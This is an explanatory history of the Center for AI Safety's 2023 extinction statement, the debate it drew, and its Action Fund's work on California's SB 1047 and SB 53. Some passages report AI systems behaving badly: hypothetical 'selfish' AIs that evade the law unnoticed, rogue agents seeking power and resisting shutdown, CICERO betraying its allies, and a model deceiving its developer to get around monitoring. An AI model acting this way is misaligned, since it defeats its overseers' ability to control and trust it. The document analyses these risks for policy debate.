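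Robustness researchers were divided over the statement. The signers included Ian Goodfellow, who helped establish the study of images altered to fool neural networks; Cihang Xie, who works on the same problem; and Sharon Li, whose work on out-of-distribution detection built on the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. Dawn Song, an expert on the security of AI systems, and Jacob Steinhardt also signed, but they supervised Hendrycks's doctorate at Berkeley and co-wrote several of his papers, so their signatures are less independent than the others.

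Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, five of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also signed the 2023 warning about extinction. *Concrete Problems* had given accident research its standard list of problems and had deliberately left out superintelligence. The signatures don't show that the five had changed their minds, because leaving a danger out of a paper is not the same as dismissing it.

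Thomas Dietterich, who had worked with Hendrycks on ImageNet-C, the test that used damaged photographs, is not on CAIS's list of signatories. The day after the launch he told VentureBeat, a technology news site, "I am baffled by the positions these prominent people are taking". He added that most researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were wildly over-reacting to the fluency of language models. Deep learning, the use of large, many-layered neural networks, had produced nearly all the recent progress in AI.

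Dietterich's remark is a public rejection of the Statement's message, whether or not anyone asked him to sign it. He had co-written ImageNet-C with the Statement's organiser, yet found its warning about extinction baffling. He was still willing to sign a statement with CAIS, and in 2026 both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, is not among the 690 names either, but people fail to sign open letters for many reasons, so we can infer little from his absence.

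### The argument for extinction

The one-sentence statement contains no argument for its claim. Hendrycks had made part of that argument in March 2023, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Evolution by natural selection can happen in any population, even one without genes or living things, if its members differ from one another, later members inherit traits from earlier ones, and those traits affect how many copies each member leaves. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions because many companies will build many versions, developers will base new systems on old ones that did well, and the systems that earn the most money or win the most battles will spread while the others disappear.

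He then asked which traits would spread. Suppose that several firms tell their AI systems to plan a marketing campaign. A scrupulous firm adds the rule "Don't break the law", and a less scrupulous one adds "Don't get caught breaking the law". The second system can do everything the first can, plus some other profitable things, so it will usually win. Its rivals must relax their rules or lose customers. Firms will also hand more decisions to AI systems, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their competitors. Hendrycks called the resulting traits "selfish", meaning that they help an AI system spread at the expense of humans. A system can be selfish in this sense without having feelings or conscious wishes.

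In Hendrycks's argument, each firm acts sensibly by its own standards, but together the firms reach an outcome none of them wanted. This requires neither a single superintelligence nor a malicious programmer, whereas the older argument of Yudkowsky and Bostrom concerns one extremely intelligent system with the wrong goal. The 2021 paper had used the Boeing 737 MAX to make a similar point about competition and safety.

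The claim about which systems will win is the argument's weak point. Humans choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and breeders have produced animals that are mostly friendly to people. Customers may avoid an AI system that lies to them, and courts can make it expensive to use one that breaks the law. Hendrycks could reply that buyers can select only for what they can see, so a system that breaks the rules without anyone noticing will have an advantage in the market. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how well people can detect bad behaviour, the problem that Hendrycks's research on monitoring and honesty was meant to solve. He also proposed giving AI agents better motives, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

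*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, appeared in June, a few weeks after the Statement. The signatories had therefore not endorsed it, but it is the fullest account of the risks CAIS had in mind. It sorts them by source into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist with no training in biology might ask an AI assistant how to make a pathogen and receive usable instructions. To show that this was plausible, Hendrycks and his co-authors described an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally penalised toxic molecules. When the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours, including the nerve agent VX and many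 compounds that it predicted to be deadlier. The researchers did not make the compounds, and making and spreading a poison is much harder than designing one, but the experiment showed that a small change could make a medical tool dangerous.

An AI race can cause disaster even if nobody wants one. In one military scenario, generals give AI systems more and more control over weapons because human decisions are too slow. A system then mistakes something harmless for an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and a war begins before anyone understands why. Hendrycks and his colleagues compared this to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Under a milder version of the same pressure, companies replace workers with AI to keep up with rivals, until people depend on the machines for basic needs.

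Organisational risks come from accidents and carelessness, as in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For instance, a biotech company might share a powerful model for curing diseases with a few trusted scientists. If one of them let it leak onto the internet, terrorists could use it to build a pathogen. The proposed remedies are mostly good management, including outside testers, security against theft, a chief risk officer, and a large share of research staff, perhaps 30%, working on safety.

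Rogue AIs are systems that escape control. If a company gave a capable agent an ambitious goal and little supervision, the agent might seek money, computing power and political influence, for the reasons that Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave, and resist any attempt to switch it off. In its summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, the Center for AI Safety cited CICERO, a program that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta had tried to make it honest, but it made false promises to its allies and betrayed them. Because players win Diplomacy by betrayal, CICERO's behavior is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave elsewhere, but it does suggest that training a system for honesty may fail when dishonesty helps it achieve its goal.

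The research CAIS recommends on rogue AIs largely follows the 2021 agenda. CAIS also mentioned KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, because researchers had found a flaw that let amateurs beat it. In 2023 Hendrycks was still citing robustness results, now as part of an argument about catastrophic risk.

The Overview is broader than the Statement, covering unemployment, propaganda, surveillance and the concentration of power, many of which could be terrible without killing everyone. It is also much more specific about policy. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted developers to be legally liable for harm caused by their general-purpose systems, and they suggested that governments might bring such systems under public control. Several of the companies whose leaders had signed the Statement would have found these proposals hard to accept.

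### How governments responded

Politicians responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it, she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that "we must first mitigate its risks" to seize its opportunities. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Statement in full in her annual State of the Union address.

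In its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said that the Statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK" and had made extinction an acceptable topic of debate. Von der Leyen's speech is the best evidence of influence, since she chose to use the Statement's words. Jean-Pierre's answer is weak evidence, because she did not mention extinction and could have given the same answer to almost any question about AI.

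The timing also makes it hard to give CAIS all the credit. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published on the same day as the Statement, noted that 10 Downing Street had already raised the risk of extinction that year and that a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it. Whatever changed Sunak's mind, CAIS did gain access to the British government, which it advised on the scientific part of the AI Safety Summit that November.

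### Did it distract from present harms?

Members of the AI ethics camp objected most strongly to the Statement's choice of subject. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* called it a fear-mongering prediction that distracted from the real problems AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked on Twitter why a problem had to be an "existential risk" to matter. She was puzzled that people preferred a story about "saving the world" to one about helping the next person.

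The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan doubted that AI itself was the main danger. They argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. If they are right, entrusting AI to a few supposedly responsible companies may be a mistake.

Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as important and urgent, and said the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" CAIS also said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that concern for the future excludes concern for the present. It's less effective against someone worried about money or time, because a minister can give only so many speeches and a foundation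 can't spend the same money on studying both rogue AI and discrimination in hiring.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the objection in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how worried participants were about each kind of risk.

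Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which troubled them considerably more throughout. If warnings about extinction crowded out other concerns, an experiment of this size should have had a good chance of detecting it.

Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence against the claim that a warning like the Statement makes ordinary people forget about bias or unemployment. But they measured opinions shortly after people read some headlines, and a year of front-page coverage might have a different effect. They also surveyed the public, while many critics were thinking of legislators, journalists and grant-makers, who have to choose where to put limited attention. Raji's objection was also partly a moral one about why people should care, which a survey can't settle.

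### Did it serve the companies?

The second charge was self-interest. *Vice* pointed out that some of the people warning about AI were making money from it, and that the Statement assumed nobody could slow the technology down. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, objected to the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies" describing AI as an independent agent. She and the philosopher Émile Torres also suspected that the warning was influenced by a group of futurist ideologies, including longtermism, that they consider dangerous.

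Critics saw two ways the companies might benefit from the warning. It might work as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. It might also encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules meant to control it. Large companies can afford licences and safety audits that would ruin a small competitor, and a distant danger could draw regulators away from present abuses. Altman's behaviour gave the critics some support. About a week before signing, he had told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law then under negotiation, a threat he withdrew within days.

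This is a possible account of the executives' motives, and it is hard to rule out because the Statement was vague and signing it committed them to nothing. One enthusiastic commenter on LessWrong called the list a credible signal that 350 prominent people could not take back, but added a correction admitting that signatories could still play down their involvement, as Schneier did the same week.

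The companies' interest in publicity and favorable regulation doesn't explain the Statement as a whole well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Russell, Bengio and most of the other professors had no AI company to promote. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Meta's leaders did not sign, though Meta would also have gained from any advantage that the rules gave to large firms. It's quite possible that CAIS and some executives were sincere and that the warning was still useful to their companies.

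### Was there any evidence?

Andrew Ng, a researcher who had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, wrote in *Existential Risk I Don't Get It* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI brought bias, inaccuracy, job losses and concentrated power, but thought its benefits to health, education and road safety far outweighed these harms. He also cited Chris Manning, a Stanford professor, who believed a large, quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the signatories' view. A LessWrong reader who had learned machine learning from Ng's courses said Ng's was the most important name missing from the list.

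In July 2023, more than 1,300 people signed a letter describing AI as "a force for good, not a threat to humanity", according to *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023). That is nearly twice as many signatures as the CAIS statement had by late 2024. But neither group of signatories was a representative sample of the field, and a person could consistently sign both if they thought AI would do good as long as its dangers were dealt with.

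CAIS's press release offered little that would change a sceptic's mind. It mentioned a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but this is evidence of public opinion rather than of the risk itself. Hendrycks compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, and noted that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The comparison with pandemics is weaker than it looks, because epidemiologists could estimate the frequency of outbreaks from centuries of examples, whereas no AI system has ever come close to wiping out humanity. The atomic bomb is a better comparison, because physicists foresaw it from theory before anyone had built one. However, they could calculate roughly how much energy to expect, and nobody can make an equivalent calculation for AI.

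In the summer of 2023, Hendrycks did make one claim that others could check. He told Scharfenberg it seemed plausible that AI would be able to build a bioweapon and hack within a year, and that within two years it could have so much runaway power that nobody could pull it back. He offered these as possibilities, but people could still switch AI systems off in mid-2025, so he was at least too early about the last one.

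The case for the Statement doesn't depend on that forecast, or on extinction being likely. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and a small chance of losing everyone might justify a great deal of effort. But the chance has to be more than a bare possibility, and the Statement gives no reason to think so except the standing of the people who signed it. Hinton and Bengio are experts on how neural networks work, but so are Dietterich, LeCun and Ng, who disagreed. To choose between them, readers had to judge the arguments in the two papers, which few news reports described.

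## What has the CAIS Action Fund done, and why did it co-sponsor SB 1047?

The people who signed the Statement called for action to prevent extinction but did not back any particular law. In 2024 the Action Fund, which CAIS's leaders had set up in July 2023 to lobby, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

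Hendrycks had argued since 2021 that companies in a race cut corners on safety and that governments usually act only after a disaster. This argument is the most likely reason the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, which was a chance to set rules before a disaster happened.

### Lobbying in Washington

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, says the Action Fund launched in 2024, though the group was formed a year earlier. This probably refers to a public event in Washington that July. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, and French Hill, a Republican congressman, gave speeches to more than 100 guests, and Hendrycks appeared on a panel with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and became a major donor to work on existential risk.

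Varun Krovi runs the CAIS Action Fund and is the only person listed on its *Action Fund Team* page. He is a former congressional chief of staff, and the Action Fund credits him with a key role in the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The Action Fund needed someone who knew how Congress spends money because its main federal goal in 2024 was to get a budget approved.

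In April 2024 five organisations, including CAIS and a trade association for software companies, sent Congress a letter asking it to fully fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to study and test advanced models. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), another of the five, the request included $48 million for NIST's main research account, and more than 80 organisations signed, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and MIRI.

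Such a broad list makes sense because the letter sought taxpayer money for research and standards and imposed no duty on the companies that signed. OpenAI supported it in April and opposed SB 1047 in August.

CAIS says the Action Fund also won $10 million for the AI Safety Institute by organising a separate bipartisan letter from members of Congress. The letter may well have helped, but the claim comes from CAIS's own review, and others were lobbying for the same money. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

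At the end of 2024, CAIS said it looked forward to working with the incoming administration. The Action Fund has been much less visible since then. A banner on its website advertises a proposal to prevent "catastrophic escalation", but the largest public campaigns of 2026 ran under CAIS's name instead.

### The author and the sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and often helps to draft it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, lists three sponsors: the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

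Hendrycks "helped craft" SB 1047, according to the Observer (2025), which interviewed him. The phrase is the reporter's and doesn't specify which clauses were his. In their June 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and his CAIS colleagues had recommended legal liability, outside testers and better security against theft, and the bill included versions of all three. Other people had proposed similar measures, so the resemblance doesn't prove that he wrote those parts of the bill.

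The other sponsors came from different traditions. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in Wiener's press release that it was time to hold "Big Tech accountable" and let the public decide how technology benefits society, and she didn't mention extinction. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with risk-scoring algorithms. Opposing such algorithms is a typical cause of the AI ethics camp.

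People who worry about runaway AI and people who worry about companies having too much power can support the same bill. The coalition behind SB 1047 later grew to include unions of actors, ironworkers and food workers, as well as the National Organization for Women. Not all of these groups focus on catastrophic risk, just as not all users of ImageNet-C do.

### Which models the bill covered

Wiener amended SB 1047 several times. The committee's June analysis explains the bill in most detail, before the final round of changes in August.

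A model was "covered" if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Each of the 80 A100 chips in CAIS's cluster can do at most about 3 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second, so the whole cluster would need about 130 years to reach 10^26. In June 2024 the committee described covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

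Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on new data. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the result was a "derivative" and the original developer still had to guard against what it might do, a rule that caused much of the later trouble.

The bill concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity.

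The definition was much wider than extinction. It included a cyberattack that cost $500 million, which would be a serious emergency but far less severe than nuclear war. It was still far narrower than the concerns of the AI ethics camp, since it excluded hiring discrimination, however widespread.

### What developers would have had to do

Under the June text, a company planning to spend $200 million on training a model would have had duties that began before training and continued for as long as people used the model.

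- Before training, the company had to protect the model from theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify the tests that the company would run and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to take responsibility for it, and the state received a copy.
- Before using or releasing the model, the company had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, add reasonable safeguards and, as far as possible, make the model's actions traceable to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not release it. From 2028 it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.
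- Afterwards, the company had to review the protocol and certify its compliance every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Incidents included theft of the model's numerical weights and a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

The standard in the protocol was "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The company would choose its own tests, and a court might later decide whether it had chosen well. A more exact rule was hard to write because, as Hendrycks and his colleagues had complained in 2021, nobody knew how to make neural networks reliably safe. Companies disliked the vagueness because they couldn't know in advance what would satisfy a judge.

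A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Some critics feared that the shutdown rule would make open-weight models illegal, since a developer can't turn off copies that other people have downloaded. The committee replied that developers needed to shut down only what they controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". This answered the legal objection, but it also meant that the rule gave no protection once a dangerous model had spread.

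The bill would also have required companies that owned very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask how they planned to use it, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut off the training. Banks follow similar rules to catch money launderers.

The June text also would have created a Frontier Model Division inside a state agency. Its staff would have reviewed developers' certificates, accredited auditors, advised the Attorney General about violations and, by 2027, begun revising the computing thresholds. The Division could not have changed the $100 million minimum, so it couldn't have extended the law to small companies. Fees would have funded the Division, and a five-member board would have supervised it, with one seat each for industry, academia and the open-source community.

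Only the Attorney General could sue over violations of these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $200 million model, that would be $20 million and then $60 million. Under the June text, the Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order to shut down or delete a model, but only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, a court could disregard that structure.

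Finally, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about suspected violations, or punish them for it. Earlier that month, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public, and the committee began its analysis with a long extract from the letter.

### What the amendments removed

In June the committee made the bill stricter by removing a "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining that its model would not be dangerous. In August Wiener made several concessions, many of them in response to Anthropic.

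- He abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, although the Board of Frontier Models survived, with nine members.
- Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from the law of negligence, in place of giving "reasonable assurance".
- They no longer risked prosecution for perjury over their safety statements.
- The Attorney General could no longer seek a civil penalty for poor precautions alone. There had to be actual harm or an imminent threat.
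- Somebody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model could not become its developer.

Apart from annual outside audits, which would now start in 2026, the August bill relied less on a regulator who could step in early and more on companies' fear of a lawsuit afterwards.

### The academics

Some of the bill's best-known supporters were academics who had signed the Statement. In an open letter that August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". Bengio pointed out that the largest companies had already promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, and that a law would oblige them to keep the promise even when a competitor was about to overtake them.

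The committee's staff similarly said that the required assessments broadly matched what the developers already claimed to do. If that was true, the bill would burden responsible companies very little. Hendrycks and others still wanted it because they expected the pressure to drop precautions to increase as models became more valuable.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, was the most prominent academic opponent. She had led the creation of ImageNet, on which Hendrycks and Dietterich based ImageNet-C. She argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee, and that big companies would therefore stop releasing open models. She said this would hurt universities, which can't afford to train such models themselves. Li had recently co-founded an AI company, World Labs, but it was far too small for the bill to cover.

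The bill exempted universities in practice, as the example of CAIS's cluster suggests, but that doesn't answer her argument, because the damage she predicted was indirect. A better reply is that the bill made companies responsible only for taking reasonable precautions against very serious harm. How many open models would have disappeared depends on how cautious corporate lawyers would have been, and neither side could reliably estimate that.

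Andrew Ng, who had also rejected the Statement, opposed the bill because he thought legislators should regulate particular applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Governments regulate bombs and kitchen appliances without holding motor makers responsible for every use.

The comparison with a motor works well for an AI system that sorts job applications, since its risks depend on how an employer uses it. It works less well for the case that worried the Action Fund, in which a model gives a would-be terrorist the expertise to make a pathogen, because a motor doesn't teach its owner how to build a bomb. Also, only the developer can test a model before millions of people have it, and existing laws against bioweapons wouldn't deter someone intent on mass murder.

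Yann LeCun of Meta also opposed the bill. Much of his disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was over the question that had divided them in 2023, whether models were likely to become dangerous enough soon enough to justify a law like this. People who thought they were not were sure the bill would do harm and considered its benefits imaginary. Amendments could not settle that question, which may be why each round won over so few of the academic critics.

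### The companies

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the size of the fines in April, warning that a penalty "could amount to many millions" because covered models cost so much to train (CalChamber 2024). That was true, but the fines were meant to be large because they were aimed at companies that spend $100 million on one model. Some technology companies supported the bill at first. An early analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" among the supporters.

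The largest developers were mostly hostile to the bill. Meta, which released its models openly, had the most to fear from being held responsible for models derived from them. OpenAI told Wiener that safety rules should come from the federal government. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act. According to *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, he replied that Congress had not done so, and that by OpenAI's logic California would never have passed its data privacy law.

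OpenAI's position was partly consistent, since Altman had asked Congress in 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models. A single national rule is also easier to follow than fifty state ones. But Altman had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and his company opposed the first serious attempt to regulate that risk in his state.

Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected to letting officials punish inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong, because the science of testing was so new that a state regulator might insist on the wrong tests. It preferred to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, with the quality of their safety protocols counting for or against them in court. It also wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division.

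Wiener accepted many of these proposals, but not all. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom, without endorsing the bill, that it was much improved and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Anthropic preferred deterrence after the event, which suits ordinary accidents because a company that expects to pay for an explosion will try to prevent one. It's weaker against the risks in the Statement, because nobody can sue after an extinction and a company has less reason to care about damages it could never pay. But a bad test written into law could waste the time of the few people able to design better ones. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in a lighter bill, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

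Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. He said that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, since he had long favoured regulating AI like any other potentially dangerous product. Hendrycks told the Observer that no other AI company had officially supported SB 1047, and that Musk did so because he "takes this much more seriously". Hendrycks was not a neutral judge, since he advised Musk's company, xAI. Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side on the bill. But xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover, so it could have burdened his own company.

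More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, many of them against their employers' position. Opponents accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he held a stake in Gray Swan, a safety company that they thought might profit from the bill. He gave up the stake in July.

CAIS's review of 2024 lists "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition for SB 1047. That figure comes from a poll, and agreeing with a pollster's short description of a complicated bill doesn't make someone part of a coalition. The review also reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 petition signatures. These are better evidence of commitment, though the numbers are small for a state of 39 million people.

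### The veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opponents turned to the governor. Some were fellow Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Among other reasons, he wrote that a law based on the cost and size of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model answering simple customer enquiries but none on a small one making decisions about patients or electricity supplies.

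The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis, quotes Newsom's veto message. In it, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he refused to accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he seems to have meant evidence of what the systems could do and how quickly they were improving.

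His point about size gained some support four months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the leading American models on tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model whose final training run it said had cost less than $6 million, so R1 would have fallen below both thresholds in SB 1047. Supporters of the bill could reply that this was a reason to cover more models, and that the largest ones would probably still be the first to acquire new dangerous abilities.

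Hendrycks blamed the veto on resistance from Silicon Valley and described the contest as "public safety vs. corporate power". That resistance probably explains part of the veto. Shortly beforehand, Newsom had said he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry, especially on open-source developers, and in his veto message he pointed out how many leading AI companies were in California. He could have believed both the economic argument and the technical one.

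### SB 53, without the Action Fund

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li was one of its three leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener cited the report's finding of growing evidence for severe risks, including AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

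| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a plan for managing the risk, and follow it |
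| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so Newsom's objection to judging models by size can't have been decisive. SB 1047, which he vetoed, required companies to prevent a catastrophe, and a careless plan could have broken the law. SB 53, which he signed, lets a large developer choose almost any plan for preventing one, as long as it publishes the plan and follows it.

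Disclosure puts some pressure on companies, because journalists, investors and rivals can read a bad plan, and a company that ignores its own promises risks a fine. But a $1 million fine is trivial to a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and no outside auditor checks whether its disclosures are true. In July the Assembly committee proposed annual audits from 2030, but the final bill left them out.

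Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, can count as a critical safety incident that the company must report. This provision is closer to the concerns of people focused on catastrophic risk than anything in the bill's predecessor, SB 1047. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote about such deception in 2022 on a forum for effective altruists.

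The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the final vote, lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project. People sometimes confuse them with the sponsors of SB 1047 because Wiener wrote both bills and the same Assembly committee analysed them.

The Action Fund has given no clear public reason for its absence. It may have wanted to concentrate on Washington, as CAIS's remark about the new administration suggests, or it may not have thought a disclosure law worth the effort. It may also have lost the people who would have done the work. Nathan Calvin, whom Encode describes as a central figure behind SB 53, used to work for the Action Fund, and Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author in 2022 and 2023, co-founded the Secure AI Project. The committee's July analysis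 still quotes Hendrycks on the danger of persuasive AI.

Wiener won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026 with help from Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The group gets money from Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

### Taking the argument to the public

By then CAIS was trying to reach people outside policy circles. In September 2026 it announced a songwriting contest about life with AI, with $25,000 in prizes, and in October it co-hosted a retreat in Los Angeles for actors and media executives. According to a CAIS press release, the aim was to raise awareness and "increase public pressure for regulatory action on AI safety".

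The biggest of these efforts is Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026. More than 60 online video creators, including the science presenter Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, asked their audiences to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. On its website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, Team Human also calls on governments to track specialised AI chips as they track nuclear materials, restrict how and when companies build new systems, and set up a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

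CAIS backs the Team Human campaign but did not formally found it. *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, names Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz as the founders. The campaign says that nobody paid the creators to join, but acknowledges that CAIS has separately sponsored some videos about AI safety, which the creators are supposed to label. CAIS will deliver the signatures to legislators in Washington and Brussels. Its press release lists Team Human among three initiatives it had "launched", which suggests closer involvement than its other phrase, "with support from CAIS".

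The campaign's public description of itself doesn't mention the Action Fund. That makes some sense legally, because the Team Human statement doesn't name a bill.

The campaign claims that the creators taking part have more than 300 million subscribers in total. Diario TI points out that this total counts someone who follows five of the channels five times, and that it isn't a count of signatures. The campaign's demands also go far beyond SB 1047. In 2024 the Action Fund wanted companies to build large models carefully, and two years later CAIS was helping to collect signatures to slow their development.

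By then, people who agreed about the danger were arguing over how to slow down. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, criticised what he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want the more careful companies and countries to stop at once, whatever their rivals do, and want worried employees to resign. Alexander supports a negotiated global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he would rather people who care about safety work at the leading companies than leave AI development to others.

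Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He conceded that he and Alexander differed less in practice than it seemed. Katja Grace (2026) described a related disagreement in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complaining that some of her colleagues treated public opinion as a wild force that would be dangerous to awaken. She thought too little regulation was a far greater danger than too much.

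CAIS had already chosen to involve the public when it supported Team Human. In its newsletter of 10 November, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it took no explicit side on whether careful companies should stop even if others do not. The newsletter presented the dispute as a choice between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible ones in the lead. Eight days later CAIS signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which denies that Anthropic, the company most often cast as the responsible one, is safe.

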